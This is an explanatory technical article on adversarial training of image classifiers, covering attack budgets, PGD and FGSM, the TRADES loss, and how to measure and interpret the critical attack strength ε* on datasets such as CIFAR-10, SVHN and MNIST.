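# What to do when the attack budget in adversarial training far exceeds the critical strength

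## Adversarial training and the attack budget

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, more resistant to inputs deliberately altered to fool it. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image slightly in the direction that most increases the current network's error, and the network learns from the changed image with its original label. The attack budget, ε, is the maximum size of this change, chosen before training.

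Most researchers use a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) argued that adversarial training behaves much like clean training (training on unaltered images) only up to a critical strength ε*. They put ε* at about 0.5/255 for a common network on CIFAR-10, which is one-sixteenth of the usual budget.

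### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007. This shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

No single shift is visible, but there are a lot of them. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Push every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign and the sum moves by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072, and the pushes all add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it buys very little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with random shifts of ±ε and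 it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong. A network that had trained on adversarial examples got 17.9% wrong. (Deep networks are not weighted sums, of course, and the argument gets weaker as ε grows.)

### What 8/255 means

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides these values by 255, so the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attack raise or lower every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. This budget appears in papers as 8/255, 0.031 or 8.

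The 8/255 budget is measured in the L∞ norm, which is the largest change made to any single value. The other common measure, the L2 norm, is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget, the attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over the image. Budgets in the two norms can't be compared by their numbers alone. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well above the usual L2 budget of 128/255, or 0.50, even though 8/255 is the smaller number.

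Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The budget on MNIST is usually 0.3, or about 76/255, which is more reasonable there because the digits are almost pure black and white. The budget has an upper limit, because an attacker who may move each value by more than half the range can turn any image a uniform grey (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*).

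### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x_i is a training image, y_i is its label and δ_i is the change to that image. L is the loss, almost always cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, so the loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

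In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which holds those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The two alternate batch by batch. Each weight update makes the old adversarial examples out of date, so the attack has to start again. With a budget of zero, the inner problem disappears and only clean training is left, so *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) treats clean training as a special case of the same objective.

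In the outer step, the trainer follows the gradient at the attacked image as if the attack were fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues instead justify it empirically, reporting that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when they trained this way.

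The inner step of adversarial training is to find the change to an input, within the budget, that most increases the loss. Doing this exactly looks intractable because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. But "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that when a handful of images were attacked from 100,000 random starting points each, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper conjectures that an attacker who relies on gradients would not do much better than projected gradient descent, the simple method it used.

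### PGD and FGSM

That method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an L∞ budget each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each colour value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge.

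For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale. With that budget, an attack can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, such as 125.

1. The gradient for this value is positive, so a brighter red hurts the network. Adding 2 gives 127, which is inside the range, and the projection leaves it alone.
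2. The attack computes the gradient afresh, because the rest of the image has moved too. It is still positive. Adding 2 gives 129, which is outside the range, and the projection sets the value back to 128.

If the gradient then turned negative, the third step would take the value down to 126.

A second limit applies near the ends of the brightness scale. This budget would allow a red value of 251 to rise to 259, but an 8-bit image can't store values above 255, so the attack clips it to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole alteration. If the alteration has length 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the projection multiplies every change by 5/6.

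The attack's name usually includes the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 and ran their hardest test with PGD-20. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels, enough to move a value from almost any random start to either edge of the range. Every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so an attack that needs less computation is desirable.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step case. It starts at the original image and takes a single step of size ε:

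$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The red value goes from 120 to 128 in one step. This works well when the loss is close to linear across the whole budget, which is roughly true for small ε but not for large ε. At large ε, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

### The TRADES loss

The min-max objective puts all its weight on attacked images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) wanted to adjust the balance between clean and attacked performance, and they derived a way to do so from a simple identity. A network fails on an attacked image either because it was already wrong about the unaltered image, or because it was right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The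 robust error is therefore the sum of the clean error and what they call boundary error.

Clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. In one example, points lie on a line where the label flips after every interval of length ε, and an attack can move each point by up to ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a flip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has the lower robust error.

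Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. In the version that later methods mostly modify, it reads

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two such lists are, and it is zero when they agree. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the penalty this way. Zhang and colleagues state it for a general loss, call the weight 1/λ instead of β, and allow the two predictions to swap places. The first term never involves the attacked image. The second never involves the label, which makes it possible to apply it to unlabelled data.

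The weight β controls the tradeoff between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. At β = 0.1, the network classified 91.3% of clean images and 26.5% of attacked ones correctly. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy by about five points on clean images and raised it by about six on attacked ones.

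### How researchers score the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget, and it means little unless the attack is named. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A better attack might always exist, so each of these figures is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget.

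AutoAttack is the usual answer to that worry. It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients, and the user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

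In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

### The practical problem

A network trained at the attack budget set by a security requirement or a benchmark can do badly on both clean and attacked images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after clean training. Adversarial training lowered that by about eight points, and PGD-20 still fooled the network on more than half of the test images. Xing and colleagues describe the same gap with the best published figures of their day, over 90% for clean training and 67% for adversarial training. The comparison is a little unfair because the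 first figure is for unaltered images and the second is for attacked ones. Larger networks and more data have since raised the second figure, but the gap is still big.

Lowering the budget would make the results look better without solving the problem the budget was meant to address. Xing and colleagues state explicitly that ε* is a diagnostic for training, not a rule for choosing the attack level. The practitioner therefore has to change the attacks used in training, the loss, the network or the data instead.

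Which of these to try first depends on why the scores are poor. The network may be too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned well from clean images predicted a single class for every input when trained against PGD. The attacks may also be too strong for the current state of the network. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) reports that PGD can push examples so far across the boundary that they land among the images of another class, which makes both very hard to fit. Or the budget may be so large that no classifier could withstand attacks of that size.

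ε* describes a training setup, meaning a dataset of a certain size, a network, a loss and the optimiser's settings. It is easy to confuse with the robust radius, which is the distance from a single image to the decision boundary of one particular trained network. If the network classifies the image correctly and the radius is larger than ε, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. True robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that meet both conditions.

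The critical strength ε* and a network's robustness can vary quite independently. When Xing and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, ε* rose from 0.5/255 to 3.3/255, but a network trained on a fifth of the data probably doesn't keep its decision boundary six times further from the images. The best checkpoint in the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues withstood a 10-step PGD attack on 56.8% of test images at a budget of 8/255, far above any ε* that Xing and colleagues measured for that dataset. Training well above ε* can therefore produce a good deal of robustness, but it is no longer safe to assume that habits from clean training carry over, such as running to the last epoch and keeping the final weights.

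## Measuring the critical attack strength

The critical strength ε* is the largest attack budget at which the adversarial training loss stays at or below the test loss that the same network reaches after clean training. In the notation of Xing and colleagues,

$$\varepsilon^* := \sup\big\{\varepsilon \;\big|\; \hat R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon),\varepsilon)\le R(\hat\theta(0),0)\big\}$$

Here θ̂(ε) is the weights from training at budget ε, and θ̂(0) is the weights from clean training. R̂ is the average loss on the training images under attack at the stated budget. R is the average loss on new images, in practice the test set. The supremum, sup, is the upper end of the range of budgets that satisfy the condition.

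Xing and colleagues wanted to know whether the weights follow the same path in adversarial training as in clean training. This is hard to check directly for a deep network, so they compared a training loss with a test loss as an easier, indirect check. A clean-trained network normally has a somewhat higher loss on new images than on its training images, because a finite training set is an imperfect sample. If this gap is Δ, an attack that raises the training loss by much less than Δ disturbs training less than sampling error already does. The critical strength ε* is the budget at which the attack raises the training loss by Δ, making it equal to the clean test loss.

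### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a linear regression has n training examples, each input x consists of d independent standard normal values, and the target y is a weighted sum of those values plus random noise. The attack may move each input by up to ε in L2 distance. Xing and colleagues prove that the critical strength is then of order √(d/n).

A formula from Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, helps explain why. For a linear model with weights β, the inner maximisation has an exact answer, and the adversarial loss becomes

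$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2\big)^2$$

The worst attack pushes each prediction further from its target by ε times the length of the weight vector, ‖β‖. Expanding the squared error and averaging gives the ordinary squared loss, plus 2ε‖β‖ times the average absolute error, plus ε²‖β‖². The two extra terms penalise large weights and so pull the estimate towards zero.

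With plenty of data and a small ε, this pull moves the estimate by about 0.8σε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Clean training also has sampling error, which typically leaves its estimate about σ√(d/n) from the true weights, or 0.1σ with d = 100 input values and n = 10,000 examples. This error hides the 0.008σ shift from a budget of 0.01, but a budget of 0.5 moves the estimate by several times the sampling error.

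Theorem 1 of Xing and colleagues covers the whole course of training as well as its end. When ε is far below √(d/n), the gap between the clean and adversarial weights is negligible at every step, relative to the sampling error. When ε is far above √(d/n), the outcome depends on how much data there is:

- If d/n stays above some positive constant, the adversarially trained weights shrink to zero, and the model predicts zero for every input.
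- If d/n goes to zero, so that examples vastly outnumber input values, the weights don't collapse, but they end up many standard errors away from the clean ones.

The second outcome isn't necessarily bad. The weights differ from the clean weights because they are trained for a different problem, and with enough data they can perform well on it.

In the theorem, "far below" and "far above" mean that the ratio of ε to √(d/n) goes to zero or to infinity as n grows, with some room for logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't fix the constant in front of √(d/n) or determine what happens when ε is, for instance, twice that value. Xing and colleagues borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, but they point out that they don't mean an exact threshold like a melting point.

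Linear regression has exact thresholds for a given dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues show that when weights outnumber examples, adversarial training returns the smallest weights that fit every example perfectly, up to a budget computable from the data. The earlier *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports the same threshold in experiments. Under the L2 norm, clean gradient descent from zero finds the same weights, so clean and adversarial training have the same solution below that budget. All-zero weights become optimal exactly when ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X holds the inputs and y the targets. Deep networks have no such formula, so the definition of ε* uses losses.

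Theorem 2 of Xing and colleagues links the weights to the losses. According to the theorem, however d and n grow, the attack's effect on the training loss is negligible relative to Δ when ε is far below √(d/n), and isn't when ε is far above it. A direct calculation suggests that this is too broad. Take 100 input values, 10,000 examples, noise with σ = 1 and a true weight vector of length 1. The clean training loss is about 0.99 and the clean test loss about 1.01, so Δ is about 0.02. By the formula above, the attack adds about 1.6ε to the training loss, which reaches 0.02 when ε is 0.0125. The weights don't move by as much as the sampling error until ε is about 0.125, ten times larger. The two thresholds have the same order when d grows in proportion to n. If networks behave at all similarly, the loss-based ε* is a cautious threshold, and the weights may stay close to their clean values somewhat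 beyond it.

Simulations by Xing and colleagues broadly support the theory on small problems. They repeated clean training 300 times to measure how much the weights vary by chance, then tested whether adversarially trained weights could plausibly come from the same distribution. With 100 examples and 2, 5 or 10 input values, the p-value dropped sharply near the predicted critical strength. They also extended the theory to two-layer networks, but only to infinitely wide ones that start from vanishingly small weights and train just one layer. The evidence for ε* in networks used in practice is therefore experimental.

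### A worked example on CIFAR-10

The critical strength ε* can be measured by training the network once on clean images, then from scratch at each of several small attack budgets, and finding the budget at which the adversarial training loss crosses the test loss from the clean run. Xing and colleagues did this with PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. They trained it for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and kept the epoch with the lowest adversarial test loss from each run.

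| Budget | Training loss under attack | Test loss under attack | Test accuracy under attack | Gap between the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.0761 | 0.1837 | 94.1% | 0.108 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.1802 | 0.2937 | 89.8% | 0.114 |
| 1/255 | 0.2148 | 0.3710 | 87.2% | 0.156 |
| 2/255 | 0.3411 | 0.5218 | 81.0% | 0.181 |

The clean test loss is 0.1837. At 0.5/255 the adversarial training loss is 0.1802, just under it, and at 1/255 it is 0.2148, which is over. Interpolating between the two gives

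$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.1837-0.1802}{0.2148-0.1802}\approx 0.55$$

so ε* is about 0.55/255, against the 0.5/255 that Xing and colleagues report. The interpolated value puts the usual budget at between 14 and 15 times ε* instead of 16 times, and nothing practical hangs on the difference.

A budget of 0.5/255 raises the training loss from 0.0761 to 0.1802, an increase that is already 97% of Δ (0.1076). The theorems' guarantee of close resemblance to clean training applies to budgets well below ε*, and training right at ε* should already differ slightly.

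The measured ε* also depends on the epoch. The definition refers to the minimised adversarial training loss, but the values in the table come from epochs 101 to 104, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Training to epoch 200 would lower that loss further and so give a higher ε* against the same clean benchmark, even though the network might be getting worse on attacked test images. Anyone comparing their own ε* with the published values should therefore use the same stopping rule. They should also use plain cross-entropy for both the adversarial and clean losses, because a loss with an added penalty, such as TRADES, isn't on the same scale as a clean test loss.

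### A faster estimate

Measuring ε* this way is slow. On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues needed 20 minutes for clean training and 10 hours for adversarial training at a single budget, so a search over four budgets takes about 40 hours. Their shortcut starts from the clean-trained weights, which should lie close to where adversarial training would end up when the budget is small, so brief adversarial fine-tuning can replace a full run. They fine-tune at a few similar budgets and extrapolate the trend in the loss to the point where it would equal the clean test loss. They report that this cuts the running time by 80%.

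Tests of the shortcut used PGD and a single-step attack that needs less compute, with one or three fine-tuning runs. All values are in units of 1/255.

| CIFAR-10 setting | ε* from full training | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 3 runs | Single-step, 1 run | Single-step, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, L∞ | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 images, L∞ | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
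| 50,000 images, L2 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 17.4 |

On the full dataset under the L∞ norm, the estimates are all within 0.04 of the interpolated value of 0.55. They are rough in the other two settings. With 10,000 images, the errors range from 48% too low to 42% too high, and under the L2 norm, every estimate is 19% to 30% too low. Using three runs instead of one doesn't reliably reduce the errors.

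That accuracy is enough to tell whether a budget of 8/255 is far above ε*, since 0.52 and 0.59 lead to the same conclusion. An estimate of 4.7 for a true value of 3.3 is more of a problem, because it makes the budget look 1.7 times ε* when it is really 2.4 times.

### Values for common datasets

Xing and colleagues measured ε* on four datasets under the L∞ norm. The table compares their values with the usual budgets, in units of 1/255.

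| Dataset | Network | Training images | ε* | Usual budget | Budget ÷ ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-1 | 50,000 | 1.1 | 8 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 50,000 | 1.1 | 8 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 1.0 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 25,000 | 4.0 | 8 | 2 |
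| SVHN | PreActResNet18 | 50,000 | 4.9 | 8 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Small network, 128 hidden units | 50,000 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Small network, 16 hidden units | 50,000 | 26.1 | 76.5 | 2.9 |

All the usual budgets exceed ε*. With the full training set, the budget is 7 to 16 times ε* on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 1.6 times ε* on SVHN and on MNIST with the larger network. Because theory gives only the order of magnitude of ε*, and in practice its value is interpolated, a budget 1.6 times ε* is hard to distinguish from one at the threshold. Someone training on SVHN at 8/255 therefore has less reason to blame the budget for poor results than someone training on CIFAR-10.

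The ratio of the budget to ε* also depends on the norm. For the full CIFAR-10 training set under L2, ε* is 24.8/255 and the usual budget is 128/255, about 5 times as large. For the same dataset and network, the ratio can be 16 under another norm.

Network size had a mixed effect on ε*. On MNIST, widening the first fully connected layer from 16 to 128 units nearly doubled ε*. On CIFAR-10, switching from PreActResNet18 to a WideResNet, which is deeper, raised ε* from 0.5/255 to 1.1/255, but making the WideResNet ten times wider had no further effect. Xing and colleagues take this to mean that even WideResNet-34-10, a large network by the standards of this literature, may be too small for adversarial training at the usual budget. It could also mean that width isn't what limits ε* on CIFAR-10.

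### Does training change character above ε*?

Xing and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that it does, all from PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

To study the shape of the loss surface, they first took a clean-trained network and an adversarially trained one, both from epoch 101, and looked for a path between their weights along which the clean training loss stays low. If the loss stays low along the whole path, the two networks lie in the same basin. The path bends at a third set of weights, which they trained to keep the loss along it low, and they mapped the loss on the plane through all three points. At attack budgets of 0 and 0.5/255, the low-loss region was almost symmetric around the two networks and contained most of the path. At 2/255 and 8/255, the region shifted towards the clean network, leaving the adversarially trained one outside the basin.

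Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes a network's weights but not its output, so part of the distance between two networks on maps like these can come from neuron order alone. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that on a path trained for low clean loss, the loss under attack can rise to a barrier partway along. When *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) reordered the neurons of adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks to match each other, the barriers between them largely disappeared.

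This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern on CIFAR-10, since the two networks at a budget of zero connected well and the drift grew with the budget. But stronger attacks might also scramble the order of the neurons more, so the maps are only suggestive evidence.

The evidence on overfitting is stronger. Xing and colleagues tracked the gap between adversarial training loss and adversarial test loss after epoch 101, dividing it by its value at that epoch. The ratio stayed small at budgets up to 1/255 and climbed at larger ones. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the gap also grows with the budget, even before late overfitting sets in. It rises only slightly from 0.108 in clean training to 0.114 at 0.5/255, then reaches 0.156 at 1/255.

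*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) independently found an effect in the same direction. It trained models at budgets from 0 to 8/255, and the gap between training and test performance under attack widened as the budget grew and was already large at 2/255. These results fit a low ε*, but a steady widening would fit a gradual change just as well as a threshold.

The third piece of evidence concerns catastrophic overfitting, in which a network training on FGSM examples at a large budget suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. Xing and colleagues tried budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 (over 255) to find the smallest that caused this. That budget was 8/255 with 50,000 images, where ε* was 0.5/255, and 12/255 with 10,000 images, where ε* was 3.3/255.

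So FGSM training was stable around ε*, as they had predicted, and one can search for ε* with FGSM, which takes less compute. But this is weak evidence that something changes *at* ε*, because with the full dataset FGSM still worked at 4/255, eight times ε*. The onset of catastrophic overfitting also depends on more than the budget. Rice and colleagues ran into it on CIFAR-10 with an FGSM step size of 10/255, and avoided it by cutting the step to 7/255.

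More recent theory gives reason to question whether a threshold exists. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction of weight space where it curves most. In clean training by plain gradient descent, sharpness typically rises and then hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. When they trained four types of network adversarially on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose at first but then gradually fell. With small random changes to the images instead of attacks, sharpness followed the same pattern as in clean training, so the attacks appear to cause the fall.

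They then analysed a toy model with two parameters. Its sharpness ends up near 2/η with no attack, but at the much lower order of η + c² with any positive budget c, so the result has no critical budget. However, it describes where training ends after unlimited time, with a learning rate that is small enough for the given budget. A weak attack could still leave training looking much like clean training throughout any practical run, which is all that ε* requires.

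The evidence supports a real change in training fairly early as the budget grows, but gives little reason to place it exactly at the measured value. Later researchers seem to have studied related questions rather than ε* itself. Xing's doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Theory for Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, restates the result, but nobody appears to have independently replicated the values in the table. It is sensible to treat ε* as accurate to within a factor of two or three. Even with that margin of error, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is clearly excessive for PreActResNet18, while 8/255 on SVHN is borderline.

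### Why more data lower ε*

Shrinking the training set raises ε* on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Halving the CIFAR-100 training set raises ε* from 1.0/255 to 4.0/255. A high ε* is therefore not a goal in itself, since discarding data is enough to raise it.

Part of the explanation is how ε* is defined. A network trained on fewer clean images has a higher clean test loss, so the adversarial training loss can be higher and still stay below it, which allows a larger budget. The adversarial training loss also tends to be lower, because a smaller set is easier to fit. Neither effect makes the network more robust. The dependence on clean test loss also makes it risky to rank datasets by ε*. With the same network and number of images, CIFAR-100 has a higher ε* than CIFAR-10, probably because having a hundred classes raises the clean test loss, and certainly not because it is easier to defend.

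Xing and colleagues' second explanation is limited capacity. A network needs larger weights to fit more images under attack, and one of fixed size may eventually be unable to fit them all. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does, was trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. The network achieved almost perfect accuracy on the training images with a guarantee against perturbations of size 1, but did much worse on the test images.

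The network in that case therefore had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images, although a network that can fit those images may still be too small to fit every image it could be given. Training also lasted 3,000 epochs, compared with roughly 100 for each ε* measurement. An ordinary network might fail to fit the attacked images in 100 epochs even if it has the capacity to do so.

ε* also falls faster with training set size than linear theory predicts. If ε* were proportional to √(d/n), cutting the data fivefold would raise it by a factor of 2.2, and halving the data would raise it by a factor of 1.4. The measured factors are 6.6 and 4. The loss calculation for linear regression gave the order d/n, which predicts factors of 5 and 2. These are closer but still too low. Neither formula is reliable enough to predict ε* for a new training set, and measuring it again takes little compute.

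More data still improve the trained network. Xing and colleagues note that a larger n makes adversarial training differ more from clean training, but also brings it closer to the right solution to the adversarial problem. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern at weak attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images, both clean and robust test error fell as the number of images and the strength of their signal rose.

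### TRADES, MART and the other remedies

Xing and colleagues also measured ε* for two alternative losses, again with PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It was 0.7/255 for TRADES and 0.8/255 for MART, a loss that puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong. Both values are higher than the 0.5/255 of standard adversarial training, so changing the loss made training slightly more like clean training, but the usual budget is still 11 times the ε* of TRADES and 10 times that of MART.

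They didn't report ε* for the other methods they mention: dynamic training, FAT, HAT and smoothing. They judge, without measuring it, that these methods, like MART, can overcome some of the problems of training far above ε* but may not solve all of them. Measuring ε* wouldn't settle the matter, because a method could leave ε* unchanged and still produce a more robust network, as extra data does.

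Their advice when the attack budget is far above ε* is to change the network's architecture to raise ε*, or to train on more data, including synthetic images. Raising ε* is meant to make adversarial training behave more like clean training, with overfitting kept under control. More data probably lowers ε* and still improves the result. Someone who tries both therefore can't use ε* to tell whether they are working, and has to look at clean and robust accuracy at the budget they need.

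## Checking whether the budget can be met at all

ε* depends on the network, the loss and the stopping rule, so a budget of 16 times ε* isn't necessarily out of reach. But the data can also make a budget impossible to meet. If two classes lie too close together, or if an attack within the budget can turn a cat into something people would call a dog, changing the network or loss won't help. It makes sense to check for this before using compute on adversarial training.

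### Separation between classes

If a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog lie within 2ε of each other, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either photo into it. The classifier has to give the halfway image a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two. One can therefore check the budget by comparing it with half the separation distance, which is the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes.

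Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance on four datasets under the L∞ norm, using exact nearest-neighbour search. The table converts their distances to units of 1/255 and compares them with the usual budgets. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest budget with no conflict in the training set |
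|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 188 | 207 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 4 | 46 | 57 | 23 |

All four budgets pass. CIFAR-10 has room for a budget more than three times the usual one, while MNIST has a margin of only about 1.2. (Yang and colleagues report wider margins on MNIST and Restricted ImageNet because they used smaller budgets there, 0.1 and 0.005.)

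Separation and ε* rank the datasets differently. SVHN has about ten times the ε* of CIFAR-10 but less than half the separation, so training behaves better on SVHN even though its data leave less room for perturbations.

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same image with different labels, and the third is mostly noise. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance is zero and every budget fails the check, even though the duplicates can cause only one error. Anyone running this check should look at the whole distribution of nearest distances and inspect the closest pairs by eye. On CIFAR-10, the check requires comparing about 1.1 billion pairs of training images.

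Yang and colleagues also proved a converse. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier gets every input right under any attack of size up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After an attack of size up to r, it is at most r from the cat class and at least r from every other class, so no other class is closer.

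This classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, but a dataset contains only a sample. More data can only reduce the distance between the closest images of different classes. The check is also very lenient because the L∞ norm counts two images as far apart if they differ a lot in any one colour value. The CIFAR-10 result means that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some colour value, which isn't surprising for photographs of different things. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that a budget can be met, though failing it badly is strong evidence that it can't.

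### The lowest robust error any classifier could reach

A few close pairs may not matter much, so it helps to know how many errors they force. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) works this out for two equally common classes.

Suppose we have four cat images and four dog images, and a cat and a dog conflict if they lie within 2ε of each other. Cat 1 conflicts with dogs 1 and 2, cats 2 and 3 both conflict with dog 2, and there are no other conflicts. Cat 1 and dog 1 form one conflicting pair, and cat 2 and dog 2 form another. Any classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong under attack, so its robust error is at least two in eight, or 25%. Two errors are enough because all four conflicts involve cat 1 or dog 2, so a classifier that gets those two wrong can get the other six right under attack.

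The general result uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as cheaply as possible. Here a match between two conflicting images costs 0 and any other match costs 1. If C is the average cost of the cheapest one-to-one matching between the classes, then

$$\text{lowest robust error}=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

In the example, two of the four matches pair a cat with a conflicting dog, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives 25% again. If every cat can be matched with a different conflicting dog, C is 0 and the best possible error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

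To apply this to a dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues compute the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other, mark pairs within twice the budget as conflicting, and pass the resulting table to a matching routine in SciPy. They used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. With more than two classes, each conflicting pair still forces at least one error, so counting pairs that share no images gives a lower bound, but the true minimum may be higher. For example, if three images from three classes all conflict with each other, at least two must be misclassified, but only one pair can be counted because any two pairs share an image.

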